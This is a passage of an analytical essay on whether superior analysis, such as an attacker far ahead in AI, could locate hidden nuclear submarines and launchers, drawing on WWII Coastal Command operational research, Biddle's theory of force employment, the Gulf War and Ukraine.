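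Hunting an SSBN differs from both kinds of battle because a submarine in hiding is not shooting at anyone. By the random-search formula, a navy with a tenth as many platforms needs ten times the sweep width, or a tenth of the area to search, rather than the hundredfold effectiveness it would need in a battle under the square law. Better analysis therefore makes up for fewer platforms more easily in a search than in such a battle. In a bastion, however, the searchers might also have to fight the defender's ships and aircraft, and being outnumbered could then be a greater disadvantage.

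### Depth charges set too deep

During the Second World War, British scientists measured what better thinking could achieve with existing weapons. In 1941, Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats, set up an Operational Research Section under the physicist Patrick Blackett. It collected data on patrols and attacks and looked for ways to improve them. By mid-1943 the section had only about 16 people in its four groups.

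Its most famous discovery concerned depth charges, bombs that explode at a chosen depth. Aircrews had set them for 100 to 150 feet. According to the Naval Submarine League, officers had based this on how deep a U-boat could go in the roughly 50 seconds between its dive and the average attack. The physicist E.J. Williams realized that a boat submerged that long could also have moved sideways in any direction, so crews would rarely hit it. They had a much better chance against boats that were still on the surface or had just dived, which Walton reports made up about 40 percent of cases. But a charge destroyed a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could not destroy a boat on the surface.

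According to Lancaster University, the scientists considered the hardware solution, a more powerful charge, but found the necessary increase in power impractical. They instead recommended a setting of 25 feet, along with better explosives, and gradually persuaded the Air Staff. American scientists later found the same mistake in their own bombs, which had been set for 75 feet. According to HistoryNet, changing the setting to 25 feet immediately made air attacks five times as deadly, and the Germans thought the Americans had a new explosive.

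Coastal Command's overall improvement was even larger. Walton reports that 2 or 3 percent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal in 1941 and about 40 percent in 1944. Analysis produced only part of this roughly sixteenfold gain. If the new depth setting alone brought the fivefold improvement reported for American attacks, better explosives, aiming and other changes would account for a further factor of about three.

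Walton estimates that each attack took at least 55,000 hours of work by aircrews, mechanics and other ground staff. At a kill rate of 2.5 percent, sinking one U-boat would take about 2.2 million hours, while at 40 percent it would take about 140,000. Even with perfect tactics, where every attack sank a U-boat, each sinking would still have taken at least 55,000 hours unless finding a U-boat also required less flying and maintenance.

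The section found several other cheap improvements.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Aircraft failed to meet distant convoys nearly 80 percent of the time in 1941 | Better search patterns and use of navigation aids |
| About 60 percent of the U-boats that crews saw had apparently spotted the aircraft first | White paint on the bottoms and sides of aircraft, which raised sightings of surfaced boats by 20 percent |
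| The worst 15 percent of radar operators in each class never detected a U-boat | Tests to remove weak operators during training |

Most of these gains could happen only once. After the kill rate reached 40 percent, further improvements could raise it at most 2.5-fold. The Germans also responded by fitting U-boats with receivers that detected British radar. By the autumn of 1942 the section had worked out that this was why radar contacts kept disappearing, but regaining the advantage required new hardware, in this case a new type of radar.

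From April 1943, U-boats stayed on the surface and fired back. In July and August, they shot down about 11 percent of the attacking aircraft. The section calculated that low-level attacks were still worth the losses. After losing 45 boats, the Germans ordered U-boats to stay submerged as much as possible. In 1944, some U-boats received snorkels, tubes that let them run their diesel engines underwater. In the last months of the war, the kill rate reached 60 percent, but aircrews saw few surfaced U-boats to attack.

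### Skill at hunting and skill at hiding

People who think intelligence would be decisive can find support in this record. Experienced officers made a serious mistake that a few scientists could correct with simple reasoning, and today's navies may be making mistakes that only a superintelligence would notice. The Gulf War also shows how badly an army can lose when its enemy has both better tactics and better technology. An attacker far ahead in AI might have both advantages, and launcher crews that use poor camouflage or follow predictable routines could then suffer much as the Republican Guard did.

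Those who expect physical limits can reply that skill only improves the use of assets that are present. A better depth setting helps an aircrew that has found a U-boat, but not one flying over empty water. The U-boats of that war had to surface often to recharge their batteries, but a nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged for its whole patrol. Hiding is also a skill of force employment. Dispersion, cover and concealment are central to Biddle's modern system, and SSBN and launcher crews train for them. By Biddle's reasoning, better sensors and weapons should make less difference against crews that hide well.

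Both readings go beyond what Biddle tested. *Military Power* covers conventional wars over territory and excludes nuclear war. An army has to leave cover to take ground, but a second-strike force only has to survive and be able to fire, so hiding should be easier for it than for the armies Biddle studied. But those armies often learned to hide after suffering losses. In Ukraine, according to Davis, each side has often adapted to the other's innovations in drones and jamming in less than 12 weeks. A disarming strike would give the defender no time to adapt, so its crews would have to be skilled beforehand.

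The Gulf War also shows how much can survive an attack by a much more skilled and better-equipped enemy. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait for almost six weeks with little opposition in the air. Biddle reports that the bombing destroyed about 48 percent of the tanks there, and less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's. Nuclear warheads would destroy a much larger area than conventional bombs, but the attacker in a disarming strike would have minutes or hours instead of six weeks.
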